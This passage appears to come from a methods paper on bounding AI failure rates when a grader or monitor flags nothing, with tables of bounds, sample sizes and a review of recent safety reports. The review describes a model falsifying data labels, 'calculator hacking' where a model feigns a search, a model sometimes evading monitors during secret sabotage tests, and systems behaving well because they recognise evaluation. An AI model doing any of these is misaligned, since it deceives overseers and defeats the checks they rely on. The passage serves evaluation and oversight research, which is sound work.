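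| Test inversion | 0.104% | 3.7% | 13% | 33% |
| Plug-in | 0.111% | 3.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Bayesian | 0.114% | 2.9% | 11% | 31% |
| Split-error | 0.157% | 0.9% | 5.8% | 24% |
| Range, floor 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 19% |

When the real sensitivity is 50%, every method that uses the validation data has a false assurance above 5%. At 20%, the range bound fails too, because the real sensitivity is below the assumed minimum. A real sensitivity of 20% is plausible, since Mohammadi's best language-model grader caught only 18% of invented promises.

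A larger validation set makes the problem worse if its failures are too easy to catch, because it gives a more certain estimate of a sensitivity that doesn't apply to the system being tested. If the grader catches 450 of 500 known failures instead of 45 of 50, the split-error bound falls from 0.157% to 0.141%. If the grader's real sensitivity is 0.5 and the system fails slightly more often than the bound, the chance that the grader flags nothing rises from 9.5% to 12%.

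Changing the statistical method does not remove the need for representative failures. Flor and colleagues say that both the traditional and Bayesian methods need validation samples that represent the cases a test will meet in the field. Feng and colleagues warn that their test certifies a model only relative to its calibration data, including any bias in the human labels. Shen and colleagues leave to future work how to transfer a grader's measured error rates from a task with many human labels to one with few.

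*ScopeBench* reports corrected violation rates, which use the grader's measured accuracy, only as a sensitivity analysis. Its main results are the violations that fixed rules can verify and an uncorrected rate that includes the grader's flags. This is cautious for ScopeBench because its grader flags too much, so leaving out the correction tends to make agents look worse. But when a grader flags nothing, leaving out the correction gives the naive bound, which is the lowest in the table.

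The argument for trusting validation data is that the alternatives are worse. Without them, the evaluator has to accept a bound of 65% or 100%, or assume a floor that nobody has measured. Even a validation set that isn't quite representative shows that the grader can read its input and recognise some failures of the right kind. Critics can also inspect the known failures and point out unrealistic ones, whereas a floor based on someone's judgement is harder to check.

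The known failures are likely to differ from the ones that remain, because developers have often trained away the failures that graders can find. Averaging over sensitivities doesn't fix this, because the Bayesian evaluator averages over values that fit the known failures. A lower limit on sensitivity calculated from those failures has the same weakness.

### Which method suits which situation?

The Bayesian bound suits a decision about one system when the evaluator has several dozen known failures that resemble the real ones. The plug-in bound is a good quick substitute if the validation set is large. It is 2% below the Bayesian bound when the grader catches 45 of 50 known failures, but 12% below when the grader catches 9 of 10.

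If an evaluator validates a grader once and then applies it to many systems, the split-error bound is the safest of the methods that use validation data. It also suits a published standard, because the standard can specify how to divide the error before anyone sees a result. Test inversion suits only programmes that collect a new set of known failures for every test, which few evaluators have the resources to do.

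The range bound is the best choice when there are no known failures, or when the known ones come from a very different source. It also helps when readers are likely to disagree with the evaluator about the grader. The naive bound is appropriate only if people who reliably recognise failures read every output, or if the grader is close to perfect on the failures in question.

The choice among methods that rely on known failures usually matters less than how well those failures match the system's real ones. In the running example, these methods give bounds between 0.104% and 0.157%, but if the grader catches only 20% of the system's real failures, the correct bound is 0.50%.

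## How should a test be planned and reported so that zero flags mean something?

The split-error bound for the running example is 0.157%. An evaluator who is still planning the test can lower it by grading more outputs, by collecting more known failures or by finding a better grader. With no flags and the 5% error allowance split evenly, the bound is about

3.7 / (n × L),

where L is the lower limit on the grader's sensitivity, 0.782 after 45 catches out of 50.

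### Outputs, known failures or a better grader

Doubling n always halves the bound. Known failures affect only L, and each additional one raises it less than the last. If the grader catches 90% of the known failures in every validation set, going from 10 to 50 of them cuts the bound by 29%, from 0.22% to 0.157%. Going from 50 to 500 cuts it by only another 10%, and no number of known failures would bring it below 0.137%.

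When choosing the size of the validation set, it helps to work out how many test outputs additional known failures would replace. With 10 known failures, an evaluator would need about 4,200 unflagged outputs to match the bound from 50 known failures and 3,000 unflagged outputs, so the extra 40 failures replace about 1,200 outputs. Another 50 would replace only about 160. These savings grow with the length of the run. At 300,000 outputs, going from 50 to 100 known failures would replace about 16,000 outputs, so a long run justifies a larger validation set than a short one.

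Feng and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns when they varied the labelled set for a toxic-comment grader from 25 to 100 items. The spread of the estimated sensitivity shrank only with the square root of the set's size. They use "oracle gap" for the statistical power lost by estimating a grader's error rates instead of knowing them.

Improving the grader is often the best way to lower the bound. If a grader's catches rise from 20 to 40 of the 50 known failures, the bound for 3,000 outputs falls from 0.47% to 0.19%. The drop is slightly more than half because the estimate of the catch rate also becomes relatively more precise. Of the safety graders that Yang and colleagues tested, WildGuard caught 23% of unsafe answers and YuFeng-XGuard caught 64%. Switching from WildGuard to YuFeng-XGuard would lower the bound about as much as testing almost three times as many outputs. But YuFeng-XGuard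 also flagged 12% of the safe answers, which would give reviewers about 360 false flags to read in a run of 3,000.

Changing the grader's instructions can also help. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a grader, and aggregating several prompts caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms than either single prompt. They warn that evaluators must choose the grader on different data from the data they use to measure it. Suppose someone tries five graders on the same 50 known failures and keeps the best. If each has a true sensitivity of 0.8 and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one catches 45 or more is 22%, compared with 4.8% for a single grader. If there are no spare data, evaluators can apply a Bonferroni correction for the five candidates, which lowers L from 0.782 to 0.742 and raises the bound to 0.166%.

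Sometimes it is best not to use a grader. The 3,000 graded outputs and 50 known failures support the same bound as about 1,900 outputs read by people who never miss a failure. If people can read that many, doing so also avoids having to assume that the known failures resemble the real ones.

### Choosing the number of outputs

Solving the formula for n gives n = 3.7/(T × L), where T is the target bound. The table shows how many unflagged outputs an evaluator needs to claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

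| Known failures | Grader caught 90% of them | Grader caught 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,600 | 19,700 |
| 50 | 4,700 | 10,400 |
| 100 | 4,500 | 9,300 |
| 500 | 4,200 | 8,100 |

The 3,000 outputs in the running example are therefore too few for this claim, even if the grader flags nothing. Splitting the 5% error allowance into 4.5% for the flag rate and 0.5% for sensitivity changes the 3.7 to 3.1 and L to 0.742, which reduces the number of outputs required from 4,700 to 4,200.

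The evaluator should validate the grader first, so that n can depend on how many failures the grader caught. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the test run is independent of the validation set. The count of 4,700 assumes one output per prompt. With 20 outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, the design effect raises it to almost 28,000, which is a cautious figure.

A good system can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the target, and the grader catches 90% of failures, a run of 4,700 outputs has only a 66% chance of producing no flags. Allowing one flag raises the chance of passing to 87%, but the run then needs about 7,100 outputs because the upper limit on the flag rate is higher after one flag than after none. The evaluator has to choose between these rules before the run.

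A tester can extend a run that has had no flags without invalidating the bound. The bound will be too low only if the run stays clean long enough for the bound to drop below the true failure rate, and the error allowance already covers the chance of that. Starting again after a flag does invalidate the bound, because with enough attempts a clean run becomes likely even when the failure rate is high.

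### How much should a clean run change someone's mind?

Kaur measures the worth of a test by its effect on belief. Suppose a system has either an elevated failure rate p or an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the run, so a Λ near 1 means the run barely changed the odds. For AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, Λ is 0.77 when p = 0.1% and r = 0.5. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the run would still give the elevated rate a 44% chance after it.

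In this formula p is the rate under whatever scoring rule the evaluator uses, so the grader's misses are hidden inside it. Writing p for the true failure rate and adding the sensitivity s gives

Λ = [(1 − sp)/(1 − srp)]^n ≈ e^(−nsp(1 − r)).

The exponent is the difference between the numbers of flags expected at the two rates. For 3,000 outputs with no flags, with p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, Λ is 0.22 for a perfect grader, 0.26 for one that catches 90% of failures and 0.74 for one that catches 20%. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, the probability of the elevated rate falls to 18%, 21% and 43% respectively.

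How low Λ needs to be depends on the stakes. Kaur sets the threshold τ at 1/(prior odds × r), where r is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. With even odds and r = 100, τ is 0.01. The 3,000 outputs and a 90% grader bring Λ down only to 0.26, which at even odds would justify release if r were no more than about 4.

The next table gives the number of clean outputs needed for several aims, with r = 0.5. The first three columns of figures are Kaur's and are for a grader that misses nothing. The last column comes from the formula with s = 0.5.

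| Aim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1%, grader catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 2,800 |
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean run at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 6,000 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 9,200 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 18,400 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every aim at a failure rate of 1%. At 0.1%, it is only enough to halve the odds, and it isn't enough for that if the grader catches only half of failures.

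If nobody can afford more than N outputs, a clean run cannot reach the threshold for any failure rate below

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × s × (1 − r)).

Kaur takes N as 100,000. Halving the odds then requires a failure rate above 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000, with a perfect grader, and above 0.007% with a grader that catches 20% of failures. For failure rates below the boundary, Kaur argues that people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

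This boundary depends on the analyst's choices. It halves if the analyst compares the elevated rate with that of a system that never fails (r = 0). The ceiling of 100,000 outputs also looks low now that graders are automated. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and at that size the boundary for a perfect grader falls to about one in a million. They also suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. This would make each output more informative, but only if the evaluator can guess where the failures are.

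Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, that the failure rates are assumptions and that the result requires approximately independent trials. Kaur also finds that, for 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful output when the elevated failure rate is above 0.13%. Above 0.27%, however, a single harmful output is also evidence for the acceptable rate, because the elevated rate should have produced several. At p = 1%, one harmful output divides the odds of the elevated rate by about 7, and a clean run divides them by about 14.

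### Testing the whole procedure on a system known to fail

The same formula covers human attackers if p and rp become the rates at which the whole procedure finds harm in a bad system and in an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the system is bad by a factor of nine. The same reduction from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean outputs at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires knowing how often the attackers succeed against acceptable systems as well as bad ones.

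To measure the first of these rates, the evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the harmful capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure catches them, and without that figure nobody can tell how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

A positive control tests more than a validation set does, because the prompts have to provoke the failure, the software has to record it, the grader has to catch it and the final count has to include it. With Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent, the grader detected problems that the gate never counted. An easier check is to mix the 50 known failures into the main run. If the final report lists 45 of them and no other output, the recording and counting worked, but this doesn't show that the prompts could have provoked a failure.

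A positive control gives too high a detection rate if the system under test recognises the evaluation and behaves well for that reason, while the reference model does not. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. The detection rate for acceptable systems is even harder to measure, because the evaluator first needs a system known to be acceptable.

### What recent reports support

Kaur looked at nine public reports on AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between outputs. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The four cases are counted by prompt, so a reader can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

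Kaur proposes a reporting template that lists the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation, the detection rate on a positive control and the strongest claim the design supports. The template has no separate line for the grader's sensitivity. The detection rate partly covers it, but the template's upper bound is the exact limit for the raw count, which is correct only for a perfect grader.

More recent reports give better counts. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model produce the final turn of each. A monitor rated every turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It gave 34 turns a 3 and none a 4, the level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI had tested the monitor on synthetic level 4 cases, but the account of the simulation doesn't give the number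 of cases or the share the monitor caught.

The same document describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the model labelled data for a simulated study of AI welfare. The model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false labels would cause.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI predicted before looking at the results that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their automated audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 conversations with a perfect auditor. The only evidence that the auditor works is that, in a retrospective test, it found "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

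In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. A grader flagged a few transcripts. Reviewers read some of these and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. The report gives neither the number of transcripts nor the grader's sensitivity.

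| Result | Outputs graded | Known failures caught | Bound for a perfect grader | Split-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, level 4 | 54,218 | not given | 0.0055% | 100% |
| OpenAI, Apollo's 20,000 runs | 20,000 | not given | 0.015% | 100% |
| Williams and colleagues, new behaviours | about 100,000, implied by the threshold | 1 of 1 | 0.003% | 0.15% |
| Souly and colleagues, sabotage | not given | not given | cannot be calculated | 100% |

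The bounds are 100% because readers have no figure for the share of failures the grader catches, so these bounds don't suggest that the systems fail often. If OpenAI had reported that its monitor caught 45 of 50 synthetic cases, the bound would be 0.0087%. Readers can also calculate the catch rate a claim requires. The claim that level 4 behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.01% of tasks holds if the monitor catches at least 55% of it, and a claim of less than 0.1% would hold at 5.5%.

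Even those levels of sensitivity are open to some doubt. OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, which it found reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. In a separate test, it instructed the model to sabotage company systems secretly, then deleted the instruction before a monitor read the record. A monitor built for that test and given the full record missed almost nothing, but the company's production monitoring sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert its security team. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary, mentions that the model can sometimes evade the monitors, but for the simulation it gives only the rough number of tasks and the relative fall in serious flags.

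Apollo's result may be stronger than the table suggests, because labels can be checked against the data. If that check misses nothing, the 0.015% bound holds, but only for one simulated task with a particular kind of prompt.

The 0.15% for Williams and colleagues is probably generous, because their one success was finding a kind of behaviour rather than a particular conversation. Calculator hacking later occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, so an auditor that noticed only one case in ten would still have a 97% chance of finding at least one among 100,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the success is limited evidence of sensitivity. They also check their forecasts by running the same graders before and after release. This tests whether they predicted the flag rate, but it can't reveal failures that the graders miss both times.

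Their experiment shows why a report should also describe the test conditions. The simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, about a twentieth of the real rate, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. At the simulated rate, a run of 3,000 outputs would contain no cases 95% of the time, compared with only 35% at the real rate.

Souly and colleagues explain that their grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to use. Planting sabotage, as OpenAI did, would have given them known cases to measure the grader on. They also let the model that ran each scenario rewind the conversation and try again, so one transcript can contain several attempts, and anyone reporting a count would have to specify whether it is of transcripts or attempts. When the institute tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's system card five months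 later, it again found no sabotage of safety research, and the card again doesn't give the number of trials.

Several other zeros in that card have no run count either. A table of workplace tests gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.0%, which after rounding could mean no cases or a few. Days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning is right, but with the missing counts a reader could work out how much the absence does establish.

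### A statement for the running example

A useful report of a zero-flag result can be short. For the running example, it could read as follows, plus a sentence on where the known failures came from.

> We drew 3,000 prompts at random from the intended use and graded one output for each. The grader flagged none. With the same instructions and threshold, it had caught 45 of 50 known failures. Before the run, we decided to split a 5% error allowance evenly between the flag rate and the grader's sensitivity. This gives a 95% upper bound of 0.157% on the failure rate, provided that the grader catches this system's failures as often as it catches failures like the known ones. If it catches a smaller share but at least half, the run still supports a failure rate below 0.2%.
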